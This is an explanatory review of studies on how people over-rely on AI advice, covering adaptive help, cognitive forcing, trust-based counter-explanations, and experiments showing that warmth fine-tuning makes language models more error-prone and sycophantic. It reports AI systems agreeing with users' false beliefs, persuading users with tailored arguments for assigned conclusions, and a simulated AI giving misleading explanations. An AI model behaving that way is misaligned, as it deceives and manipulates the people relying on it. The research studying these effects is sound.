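Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used a program to choose what help people got (*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*). Harvard's engineering school has since announced that the study was published in *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction*.

Participants were asked to choose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. Daniel, for example, is a 31-year-old cook who wants to lose weight and become more flexible, so a set with pilates may suit him better than one with running and rope skipping. The AI recommended the worse set in a little over a quarter of cases. It supported these recommendations with true but irrelevant explanations, for example that running makes the person work as hard as he can.

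In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns which actions bring it the most reward. This program learned from records of 142 people who had done the task with randomly varied help. Before each question, it took account of five things:

- **Need for cognition:** whether the person scored high or low on four questionnaire items.
- **Initial skill:** how well the person did on a few questions without help at the start.
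- **Skill on this kind of question:** how often the person had been right so far when the same consideration, such as safety or a medical condition, decided the answer.
- **The deciding consideration:** which of four such considerations the current question turned on.
- **The AI's confidence:** whether the AI was certain, which again meant whether it was right.

Together these gave 64 possible situations. In each one, the program could show the recommendation with an explanation, show only the explanation, put both behind a button, or show nothing. A user shown only the explanation might read that pilates helps with flexibility and then have to work out which set to choose.

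The reward was *r* = (1 − λ)*p* + λ*d*. Here *p* is 1 if the person answered the current question correctly and 0 if not, and *d* is the same for a later test question without AI help. The weight λ ranges from 0, where only immediate accuracy (*p*) counts, to 1, where only learning (*d*) counts. A combined version used 0.5.

For each situation, the program chose the form of help with the highest estimated reward. When only accuracy counted, this meant choosing the help that had most often led to a right answer in similar past cases. The program had little data to learn from, with about 3,400 answers, or roughly 13 for each combination of situation and help.

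The versions trained for accuracy treated people high and low in need for cognition similarly. When the AI was right, they mostly showed its recommendation and explanation. When it was wrong, they mostly showed nothing, although they sometimes offered the button to people low in need for cognition. This had nearly the same effect as showing nothing, because these people clicked the button only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for people high in the trait. The versions trained for learning treated the two groups more differently, and more often gave people low in need for cognition an explanation alone or a button.

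Buçinca and colleagues then tested these versions on new participants, 316 in the first experiment and 964 in the second. The table shows accuracy results for the accuracy-trained version and learning results for the learning-trained version.

| | Accuracy with the AI's help | Learning, tested without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Low need for cognition, first experiment** | Better than always showing the recommendation | Better than the accuracy-trained version, but no better than always showing the recommendation |
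| **High need for cognition, first experiment** | Better than always showing the recommendation; 75 per cent, against 71 for the AI alone | No significant difference |
| **Low need for cognition, second experiment** | Better than all non-adaptive help; 77 per cent, against 73 for the AI alone | No significant difference |
| **High need for cognition, second experiment** | Better than all non-adaptive help | No significant difference |

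The non-adaptive help in the second experiment included always showing the recommendation, always showing only the explanation, and choosing the type of help at random. People low in need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from full recommendations, but also followed the AI's errors more often. Making people work out the answer can teach them about exercise without making them better at noticing a misleading explanation.

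The gain in accuracy appeared in both experiments and in both groups, which is good evidence that choosing when to help can beat always helping, but much weaker evidence for adapting to personality. Every participant who got an adaptive version got the one for their own level of need for cognition, so nobody knows whether the other group's version would have worked as well. It probably would have, because the two accuracy-trained versions were so similar.

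A real assistant would also gain less from withholding answers, because it can only estimate when it is wrong. Suppose it gets 25 of 100 questions wrong, and its confidence estimate flags 15 of those errors but also 15 of the 75 right answers. Withholding every flagged answer would prevent up to 15 mistakes, but users would also lose 15 correct recommendations. People who could have caught the errors themselves would lose the most, which is a better reason to treat users differently than anything these experiments tested directly.

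An assistant may be able to adapt its help to each person without a personality test. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that starts with no information about a person and learns from their decisions which form of support works best for them. The tool doesn't have to ask people how much they like thinking, but it still needs information about which decisions were good, and it builds up a record of each user.

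Buçinca and colleagues worry about such records because an employer could use scores for skill or motivation to discriminate between workers. They want users to decide what the system tracks and what it aims for. The aim matters because a user who wants to learn about exercise needs different help from one who only wants the right answer.

### Making everyone think first

The interest in need for cognition goes back to an earlier study of cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong a quarter of the time.

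Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one version also showed the AI's confidence when that confidence was low. Others were given one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, in which they had to click to see the suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds.

When the AI was wrong, people who were immediately shown its suggestion picked the right ingredient to remove only 8 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for people given cognitive forcing and 49 per cent for people with no AI. Forcing also reduced the share who followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient from 64 to 48 per cent. The note about confidence made no significant difference, which suggests that stating doubt may not be enough. Raees and Papangelis also list showing the AI's uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on reliance.

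However, forcing did not significantly improve overall accuracy. People picked the right ingredient more often on a quarter of the questions, which should have raised the total by about 5 points, but it rose by only one point, from 56 to 57 per cent. They therefore probably benefited less from the AI's right answers.

The researchers then split participants in half by need for cognition. The table shows their results when the AI was wrong. The full task was to choose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement.

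| | Low need for cognition: immediate suggestion | Low: cognitive forcing | High need for cognition: immediate suggestion | High: cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Completed the full task correctly** | 3% | 6% | 2% | 11% |
| **Picked the right ingredient to remove** | 9% | 26% | 8% | 29% |
| **Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient** | 50% | 37% | 77% | 57% |

On the full task, only people high in need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking, improved significantly. Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing mostly helped this group, and warned of *intervention-generated inequality*, in which a measure widens a gap by helping an advantaged group more.

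But the evidence for unequal benefits is fairly weak. Both groups got much better at picking the right ingredient, and both followed the AI's wrong choice about a quarter less often than before. The paper reports separate tests for each group but no direct test of whether one gained more than the other. Judging by the reported margins of error, even the difference on the full task could be due to chance.

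The last row also contradicts Ibrahim and colleagues' description of this experiment. People low in need for cognition followed the AI's errors less often, not more. They did worse on the task overall partly because they made more mistakes of their own. An assistant that protected only them would have missed many of the people who followed its errors.

People high in need for cognition liked and trusted the AI less when they were forced to think first, while other people's ratings hardly changed. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest that people low in the trait might accept and benefit from stricter measures, but they did not test this.

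A protection applied equally to everyone can thus help some people more than others, especially if it depends on their willingness to make an effort. The tenant who dislikes fine print can sit through a 30-second wait without thinking about her lease. Withholding answers that are probably wrong requires less effort from her, and in the later experiments it raised accuracy in both groups. A developer who can't identify errors well enough to withhold them may still need to make users think, in which case the choice of task matters.

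Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, compared two such tasks with 214 people who were reviewing an AI's plans for pieces of writing. One was to identify the plan's unstated assumptions, and the other was to consider how the result would change if a key step were different. The assumptions task reduced over-reliance the most and did not make the work feel more demanding. Doing both tasks brought no further benefit. Personal traits affected how often people revised their judgements, but over-reliance depended mainly on which task they were given. Participants thought the second task was more helpful, so if users could choose between them, many might pick the less effective one.

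## Responding to a user's trust from moment to moment

The Harvard researchers classified people only once, in the first six minutes, and some who were careful then became less careful later. An assistant might avoid outdated labels by tracking a user's trust throughout a session and changing how it helps when that trust becomes very high or very low. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this idea in *Adjust for Trust*.

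### Thirty decisions and thirty ratings

In their experiments, laypeople answered school science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for invented patients. Each person made 30 decisions. For each one, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence, and then gave a final answer. They then learned which answer was right and rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them. Each condition had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors.

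The doctors' AI was right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the doctors on their own. Laypeople were right 67 per cent of the time on their own. They got either the same kind of AI, whose stated confidence matched its accuracy, or an overconfident one that was right 64 per cent of the time.

Because people answered first, the researchers were able to limit their analysis to cases where the person and the AI disagreed. They defined over-reliance as giving up one's own answer for a wrong one from the AI. Doctors switched to 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. They also rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 per cent otherwise.

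These figures pool all the doctors' decisions, so some of the difference may be between trusting and sceptical doctors rather than between each doctor's more and less trusting moments. If most of the difference is between doctors, asking each one once might work nearly as well as asking 30 times.

### Reasons for and against

The researchers then had the AI respond to the participant's latest trust rating. When trust was below 5, it added three or four sentences supporting its answer. When trust was above 8, it added a counter-explanation or, in another experiment, the participant had to wait ten seconds before giving a final answer. When trust was from 5 to 8, the AI gave only its answer and confidence.

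One of the invented patients was a seven-year-old boy with a fever, a sore throat and a hoarse voice. The AI correctly diagnosed acute laryngitis, and its counter-explanation was that pain around the right tonsil might point to tonsillitis or pharyngitis. GPT-4o had written the counter-explanations in advance, under instructions to give a convincing reason against each answer even if the answer seemed right. The extra doubt therefore depended on the doctor's trust, not on how uncertain the diagnosis was, although the doctor could still see the AI's confidence score.

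Showing counter-explanations when users' trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23 per cent compared with no intervention, depending on the task and the AI, and improved accuracy by 8 to 20 per cent. The sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates fell by 19 to 36 per cent, so in at least one of the three settings people must also have become better at accepting right answers. A weak objection may have reassured them. For example, the right answer to a science question about why water dissolves salts well was its strong polarity, and the counter-explanation was only that low pH "could potentially" help too.

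Supporting explanations had a similar benefit at low trust, reducing under-reliance by 13 to 31 per cent. The ten-second pause also reduced inappropriate reliance at high trust and improved accuracy, but the researchers tested it only on science questions. For low trust, they tried a ten-second message saying that the AI was thinking. This was untrue, since the AI did no extra thinking, and it didn't help.

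Other ways of expressing doubt can backfire. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions along with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Highlighting the words the model was unsure of raised agreement with the chatbot from 67 to 73 per cent. When a diagram showed the uncertainty of each step in the model's reasoning, people searched the web on 25 per cent of questions, down from 34 per cent. Neither display significantly changed accuracy. Some people may have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking.

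### Is the timing what helps?

A developer could avoid measuring trust by showing everyone a counter-explanation every time. Srinivasan and Thomason tried this too, and it helped less. With the overconfident AI, people whose trust was high did worse than they did without counter-explanations. Perhaps people stop reading a caveat that comes with every answer. If so, warnings would work only while they were fairly rare, which is a good reason to adapt them to the user.

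The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The significance tests compare trust-based counter-explanations with no counter-explanations, not with constant ones. Looking only at moments of high trust also undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, because counter-explanations can change how people rate the AI afterwards. Anyone who still gives it a 9 after reading 20 counter-explanations may be unusually easy to convince, and might have done badly in any group.

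The samples are also small. When the researchers calculated over-reliance for each person, they left out anyone with fewer than three relevant decisions. That left fewer than ten people in most conditions for moments of high or low trust.

In another experiment, 60 laypeople answered science questions with help from a real language model, the small Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered each question ten times, with reasoning, and recommended its most common answer. When trust was high, users also saw the reasoning for the other answer if the model had given it at least once. When trust was low, they saw the reasoning for the recommended answer. The table shows the results.

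| | No intervention | Help based on trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Over-reliance when trust was above 8** | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| **Under-reliance when trust was below 5** | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| **Accuracy when trust was below 5 or above 8** | 58.4% | 67.8% |

This design is more honest than the one with the simulated AI, because users saw a counter-explanation only when the model's own answers had disagreed. But the paper reports no significance test for these figures, and no comparison group saw the opposing reasoning whatever their level of trust. The improvement may have come from showing people that the model's answers conflicted, which a developer could do for everyone. The warnings would also be rare if the model's answers usually agreed.

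### Estimating trust without asking

All these experiments relied on users reporting their trust after every decision. Asking for the rating seems to have had little effect on over-reliance, which was 35 per cent among people who rated their trust and 37 per cent among people who didn't. But few users of a public assistant would put up with a rating form after every answer, and users who worked out that a trust rating of 9 brings a ten-second wait might start giving an 8 to avoid it.

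Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried to estimate trust from each session's history. Their simplest method used the AI's accuracy over the last five questions. Another compared the AI's accuracy so far with the user's. Two more kept a running score that rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong. The last was a statistical model trained on 45 other sessions. They tested all five methods on 30 new sessions, or 900 decisions.

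They measured success with the *F1 score*, which combines two quantities. *Precision* is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real cases that it catches. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect detector scores 1, and a detector with low precision or low recall gets a low score. The five methods scored between 0.345 and 0.495 at detecting moments of high trust.

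Suppose trust was high before 180 of the 900 decisions. A detector with precision and recall of 0.495 would catch 89 of those moments, miss 91 and raise 91 false alarms. Flagging every decision as high-trust would give a precision of 0.2, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.33. On that assumption, the worst of the five methods was barely better than treating everyone as highly trusting all the time.

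At least four of the methods also used information that an assistant ordinarily lacks, namely whether its earlier answers were right. But none used anything the user had written, because participants only clicked on options. A language model that reads the conversation might do better. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest training one to do so but didn't test this.

Participants got immediate feedback, which gave them a reason to trust the AI less after a mistake. People rarely get such feedback in ordinary use, and the experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that without it they may not become warier. If a user's trust stays at 9 for months, a rule that responds to high trust will add a counter-explanation to every answer, which worked less well.

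### Comparing trust with trustworthiness

Even a perfect measure of trust would not show who trusts too much, because that also depends on how reliable the assistant is. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest that future systems consider whether a user's trust matches the assistant's reliability.

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that attempts this comparison. It keeps two estimates between 0 and 1, one of the user's trust (*H*) and one of the machine's trustworthiness (*M*), and calculates the gap between them:

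Δ = *H* − *M*

The system records overtrust if the gap is larger than a threshold τ, and under-trust if it is below −τ. The threshold was 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial ones and 0.08 for hiring.

The estimate of trust started from a questionnaire and changed as the user accepted or rejected each response and rated it for qualities such as reliability. The estimate of trustworthiness started at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general knowledge benchmark. After that, it depended on a human operator, who sometimes inserted flaws into the chatbot's responses or had the chatbot correct flaws, and recorded how serious each change was. The participants did not know about the operator.

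In one session, a participant with no legal background had a trust score of 0.876. The operator then inserted a second flaw, which lowered the machine's score from 0.730 to 0.492 and left a gap of 0.384 between the two scores, more than six times the threshold. But the system lowered the machine's score before the participant had seen the flawed response, so this "overtrust" was partly due to timing. After the participant read and rated the response, the trust score fell to 0.650 and the gap to 0.158, which was still overtrust by the system's definition.

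Fifteen people used the chatbot over 144 recorded steps. When the system detected overtrust, it was supposed to show a standard warning to verify the output and have the chatbot explain its uncertainty and limits. The warning alone left the trust score unchanged on 21 of 26 overtrust steps. Corrections were meant only for users who trusted the chatbot too little, but they narrowed the gap on all six overtrust steps where the operator used them.

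However, the corrections closed the gap because they improved the answers, not because users became more careful. The operator recorded each correction as evidence that the chatbot was trustworthy, which raised its score, and users' trust rose on three of the six steps. Better answers are good for the user, but correcting answers, like hiding wrong ones, doesn't require knowing how much anyone trusts the assistant.

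The results provide less evidence about the prescribed explanations. Explanations that only added information narrowed the gap on one of four overtrust steps. The operator explained the chatbot's uncertainty, as the policy required, on only one overtrust step, and the gap narrowed there. The operator also chose when to step in, so even the comparison with corrections isn't a fair test. Ding and colleagues present the study as a trial of the system and do not claim to have measured the effects of these actions.

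The trial exposed problems with the formula. All 15 sessions began in under-trust, because the trust scores from the questionnaires ranged from 0.54 to 0.75 and the machine's benchmark score was 0.925. A benchmark score is weak evidence of whether a chatbot can interpret a particular lease. The system also found a mismatch on 103 of the 144 steps, so it would have intervened most of the time. The researchers gave legal tasks the lowest threshold to make the system most sensitive there, yet legal tasks triggered it least often. Subtracting one score from the other makes sense only if a score such as 0.8 means the same thing on both scales, and nobody has shown that it does.

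### When accepting the answer is justified

CRiDiT estimates trust mostly from whether users accept or reject answers. These choices have an effective weight of 0.845, and users' own ratings have 0.155. It counts an acceptance as evidence of trust whether or not the answer was right.

On its own, the behavioural part of the score is (*r* + 2*a*) / (*r* + *s* + 2), where *r* is the number of responses the user has accepted, *s* is the number she has rejected, and *a* is a starting assumption about her trust. If *a* is 0.5 and the tenant accepts ten answers and rejects none, she scores 11/12, or 0.92. If the machine's score is 0.73 because of an earlier flaw, the gap is 0.19 and she counts as overtrusting, even if all ten answers were right and she checked each one against her lease.

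If she rejects two of those ten right answers at random, her score falls to 9/12, or 0.75, and the gap falls to 0.02. By this measure, those two mistakes make her well calibrated.

Counting accepted answers as trust therefore mistakes justified reliance for overtrust. The full system also uses her ratings, which can change the numbers but can't show which answers she was wrong to accept. Someone has to know which answers were wrong, as experimenters do with probe questions. Raees and Papangelis add that people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't trust, so acceptance is not even a dependable sign of trust.

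Records of ordinary conversations are no clearer. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify 489,283 exchanges between users and chatbots. In about three-quarters of them, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7 per cent of these replies. Biswas and Lin label the rest "accepting", which means only that the user continued without doing either. If the tenant reads her lease, finds that the assistant was right and asks how to address the letter, her reply gets the same label as that of a user who never checked.

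Biswas and Lin also found that checking and challenging were concentrated in certain conversations. Users who questioned one answer seemed likely to question the next, but this link was much weaker once the researchers accounted for differences between conversations. This is some reason to doubt that one sceptical reply is good evidence of a user's state of mind a moment later.

Typing patterns can reveal extreme cases. In *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, Davalos and Zhang (2026) trained a program to recognise people who paste in an AI's whole text or code and edit it lightly. Its F1 scores were at least 0.997, far above those of the trust estimators. But the researchers had simulated the pasting, with large blocks of text arriving at once, so these cases were easy to spot. The program was much worse at distinguishing people who used AI suggestions along the way from people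 who used little or no AI.

In the same data, writers kept 93 per cent of the text the AI inserted. They may have accepted it uncritically, but the suggestions were short, the writers had chosen them, and they typically paused for almost three seconds after accepting one, so they may have kept the text because it was good. Davalos and Zhang therefore say that a flag should be used only to start a conversation with a student, never as proof of misconduct.

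Liu and colleagues likewise warn that the behaviour they link to over-reliance can come from a tight deadline, low motivation or not knowing that chatbots make things up. They had too little data to build a predictive model. But some of the help they propose does not require knowing why a person behaves this way. If someone keeps copying an assistant's answers into a document, for instance, the system could highlight the names and numbers worth checking. When the tenant copies "thirty days" into her letter, a highlight on the number is useful whether she trusts the assistant too much or is in a hurry.

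## Does a warm or personalised style change what people believe and do?

The experiments so far changed which answers, reasons and warnings users saw, and when. They don't show whether an assistant's tone matters too. A friendly tone might make people more willing to accept a wrong answer. Training a model to be friendly might also make it give more wrong answers, which would harm even users who ignore its tone.

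### Warmer models make more mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the answers themselves in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. (*Sycophancy* here means agreeing with what a user believes, whether or not it is true.) The Oxford Internet Institute researchers took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite all 3,667 of ChatGPT's replies in a warmer tone without changing the meaning or facts.

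The researchers then used these conversations for *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on examples of the replies it should give. They fine-tuned five models from 2024: GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and two versions of Llama, with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

The original and warm versions answered the same questions on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The originals got 4 to 35 per cent of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, with the smallest increase for trivia (4.9 points) and the largest for medicine (8.6 points). The abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any of the four tasks.

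The researchers also added remarks to the questions saying, for example, that the user felt sad or believed a false answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the original models.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 7.4 |
| **Admiration for or deference to the model** | 5.2 |
| **Sadness** | 11.9 |
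| **A false belief** | 11.0 |
| **A false belief and an emotion** | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness on their own made no significant difference. In one example, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model replies that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees that it is flat.

When users stated a false belief, the warm models made about 11 points more errors. Sycophancy accounts for only about 4 of those points, because the warm models already made about 7 points more errors when users stated no belief.

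GPT-4o marked the responses in these tests and no users took part, so the study can't show whether anyone would have believed the answers. But it does show that a change meant to affect only tone can also change the content of an answer. If the tenant tells a warm model that she is miserable and thinks she owes fourteen days' notice, the model may be more likely to confirm her mistake, which makes its answer worse regardless of how much she trusts it.

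### Is the warmth to blame?

Retraining can damage a model whatever the examples contain. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, could also increase errors, though the effect was smaller and less consistent.

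Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the retraining caused most of the drop in accuracy. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations from the same kind of public collection, using either the original replies or warm rewrites. Llama-8b's score on common misconceptions fell from 74 to 65 per cent with both versions. DeepSeek-R1's trivia score fell from 49 to 35 per cent with the original replies, but only to 44 per cent with the warm ones.

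The two results may be compatible, because the tests used models of different sizes and different training text. At least two of Shi's three models have only 8 billion parameters, and any retraining may degrade small models more. Llama-8b was also the only model in the Oxford study to lose general knowledge, and the test of cold training used larger models. The cold models were trained on rewritten replies, while Shi's neutral models were trained on ChatGPT's original text, which may have contained worse answers.

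In another experiment, Shi and colleagues used 4,803 training examples that were closer to the test questions. One version was warm throughout. The other matched its tone to the subject: direct for maths, logic and law, professional for medicine and safety, firm for questions that invite sycophancy, and warm only for emotional support. The table gives scores on an honesty test, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true.

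| | Original | Warm throughout | Tone matched to subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| **Qwen3-8B** | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Using a warm tone throughout lowered every model's honesty score, and every model scored higher when its tone matched the subject than when it was always warm. Scores on common misconceptions changed little in either version. Despite the paper's title, these results don't show that warmth is harmless. Choosing a better tone also came nowhere near eliminating sycophancy. At best, Llama-8b resisted the user's opinion in 9.6 per cent of cases, up from 3.7 per cent.

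A study that changed a model's warmth without retraining it also linked warmth to sycophancy. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made Llama-70b more or less *relationship-seeking* by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal calculations. Relationship-seeking covers humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 37 per cent at the coldest setting to 89 per cent at the warmest. Most of its other test scores changed little except at the extremes.

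The effect of tone depends on the model. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) covers 13 small open models. Playing an agreeable character made some of them more sycophantic, made others less so, and had no effect on the rest.

A developer who changes a model's tone therefore has to retest its accuracy, including on messages from sad or mistaken users. Shi's results also suggest matching tone to the question, which doesn't require profiling users or estimating how gullible they are. The tenant could get a direct answer about her notice period and a warm one about leaving her partner.

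### The same answer in a friendlier tone

Evidence on whether people believe a warm assistant more is mixed. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues on checking chatbots' answers, participants used either a warm or a neutral chatbot, and both gave the same wrong answers. For instance, both said the single man-eating animal responsible for the most deaths was the Anopheles mosquito, when the right answer was a tigress. People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. The researchers think this was probably because people relied on the friendlier chatbot when they were unsure.

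*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), a larger experiment by the same three researchers, found no such effect. They asked 407 people whether a fictional city should set aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier, as experts recommended. An assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Its style was either neutral or warm, and the warm version added praise such as "Great question" and a few emojis. For half the participants, the assistant also explained its points with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies.

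The neutral assistant without analogies was the most persuasive. It lowered people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points more, on a 100-point scale, than an assistant that added only warmth or only analogies. An assistant with both warmth and analogies was about as persuasive as the neutral one. Decisions hardly differed between versions. With each one, between 54 and 60 per cent of those who had first approved the budget later rejected it.

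This task had no right answer, so it couldn't measure over-reliance. But the researchers suggest the neutral assistant may have seemed cold and competent. If so, an assistant that becomes colder with people who trust it too much could make them believe it more.

Supportive wording can affect one kind of trust without making people much more likely to follow advice. In Su's *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, a University of Washington student thesis, 227 people read a chat in which a woman asked an AI about either a security alert or wearing a mask on the bus. The AI gave the same advice on each subject, in either supportive or precise wording.

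Supportive wording increased emotional trust, the feeling that the AI cares, but emotional trust predicted following the advice only when the stakes were low. Trust in the AI's competence was a better predictor overall, and precise wording did little to increase it. The difference between high and low stakes may instead be due to age, because Anna, a character in the stories, was over 60 in the high-stakes ones and a student in the low-stakes ones.

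On this evidence, reducing warmth is an unreliable way to stop people from believing errors. One experiment supports reducing it, another suggests the opposite, and Su's thesis doesn't test wrong advice.

### Arguments built around the user's life

Personal information had a clearer effect on decisions when an assistant built its arguments around it. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, tested this separately from matching the user's way of talking. They asked 240 Americans with stock market experience to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but unnamed, and any order was reasonable. After discussing their ranking with GPT-5.4, which argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned it in advance, participants ranked the companies again.

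The assistant matched its style to the personality of half the participants, for instance by using exclamation marks and emojis with extraverts, and used a flat tone with the rest. Separately, half of all participants got arguments that drew on their job, income, age, household, location and values. Neither change affected the facts about the companies or the AI's ranking.

An assistant that tailored its arguments to the tenant might tell her that someone on a nurse's pay can't afford an extra month's rent, so she should give thirty days' notice today. Mentioning her pay makes the advice feel more relevant to her, but it isn't evidence that thirty days is the right notice period.

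The table shows how many people changed their ranking after the conversation.

| | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| **Style matched to personality** | 40.8% | 53.3% |
| **Arguments tailored to circumstances** | 35.0% | 59.2% |

The difference for tailored arguments is very unlikely to be due to chance, and they also moved people closer to the AI's ranking. The difference for style was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes.

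Style may still have an effect. A difference of 12.5 points would matter if it were real, and participants noticed the change of style much less than they noticed the tailored arguments. The comparison group got a flat tone, not a mismatched one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of matching someone's personality from the effect of sounding livelier.

People who got tailored arguments did not rate the AI as significantly more trustworthy, likeable, intelligent or correct, but they did feel it had influenced them more (5.2 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for the others). A system that intervenes only when a user's trust rises would probably miss this kind of influence. However, tailoring had no detectable effect on how likely people said they were to invest in each company, so it may have changed their rankings more than their enthusiasm.

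Personal circumstances can be good reasons for choosing an investment; someone close to retirement, for example, may sensibly want less risk. But the researchers rotated the AI through all six possible rankings regardless of who the participant was, so it used people's circumstances to support whichever ranking it was given. The flood-barrier analogies may have failed to persuade people because a hobby has nothing to do with a city's budget, whereas income and age are clearly relevant to investing.

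In an exploratory analysis, Rahman and colleagues compared the 152 people who called themselves beginner or intermediate investors with the 88 who called themselves advanced or expert. The less expert group felt more influenced by the AI, and their confidence rose by 9 points out of 100, compared with 4 for the others. They also changed their rankings more often (52 per cent compared with 39 per cent), but that difference was not significant after correction.

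Tailored arguments did not have a reliably larger effect on the less expert group, so the experiment gives little support for restricting them only for novices. However, everyone in it had invested before, and complete beginners might respond differently.

The results support a limit, for all users, on using personal facts to push a conclusion. An assistant should still use personal facts that change the answer. If a tenant has uploaded her lease, an assistant that ignores it to avoid personalisation may give her the wrong notice period.

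### Attachment at different levels of warmth

A few minutes of conversation can't show whether someone is becoming emotionally dependent, so Kirk and colleagues followed almost 2,000 British adults for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of five settings of the same model, from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday, about either personal matters or politics.

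People given the two warmer settings felt sadder when the week's conversations ended than people given the two colder ones (by 6 points out of 100), felt better understood (by 10 points), and were more interested in seeking AI companionship in future (by 6 points). These effects were larger at the moderately warm setting than at the warmest, so making a very effusive companion slightly cooler may make users more attached to it.

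The researchers put ordinary Llama at 0 on their scale, the moderately warm setting at 0.5 and the warmest at 1. They estimate that the median model released in 2025 scored about 0.28, so the typical assistant was already fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment.

The appeal of the warmer models faded during the month. People rated them 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. Meanwhile, people became sadder about the conversations ending, especially with the warmer models.

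Over the month, 23 per cent of participants came to like the AI less but felt sadder about stopping, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependency. They estimate that the warmer models produced one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when people also discussed personal matters. But these ratings alone don't establish emotional dependence, which also requires harm.

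The warmer settings had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but that comparison concerns topic, not tone. A month-long study of a general sample also provides little evidence about people who were already vulnerable or who talk to a chatbot for hours every day.

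Coldness had a drawback as well. Among participants who chose to say goodbye to the AI at the end, 15.8 per cent of those at the coldest setting felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent at the other settings. But people rated the colder models as equally helpful on average and found them more engaging as the month went on.

These findings support a somewhat cooler default for everyone, but not the coldest setting. They give less support for making an assistant cooler only after someone becomes attached, because the experiment didn't test changing the tone partway through, and a sudden change might distress the people it is supposed to protect.

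### Better answers or more sceptical users

Keeping the model accurate is a more promising way to protect users from factual errors than changing its tone for certain users. Suppose users accept 80 per cent of a model's wrong answers, as they did in Shaw and Nave's first study. If the model gets 20 questions in 100 wrong, users will accept 16 of those errors. If warmth training raises the number of wrong answers to 27, they will accept about 22.

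To get back to 16 by making users more sceptical, a developer would have to cut the share of wrong answers that users accept to 59 per cent. That is a slightly larger proportional cut than cognitive forcing achieved in the experiment with low-carbohydrate meals, and users might also reject more right answers. Restoring the model's accuracy would prevent the extra errors without that risk, and nobody would have to identify the users who trust it too much.

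Unhappy users may want kindness as well as a correct answer, so the results on sadness do not necessarily justify making the assistant colder to them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement. A warm assistant could tell the miserable tenant that it is sorry she is having such a hard time, and that fourteen days' notice is not enough.

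## Who becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot: the OpenAI and MIT studies

Kirk and colleagues mostly compared averages for large groups, and an average can hide a few people who become badly attached. To find out who these people are, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran two studies of ChatGPT, published in March 2025. In one, OpenAI used software to look for signs of emotion in real conversations. In the other, the researchers had people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks and tracked their loneliness and dependence.

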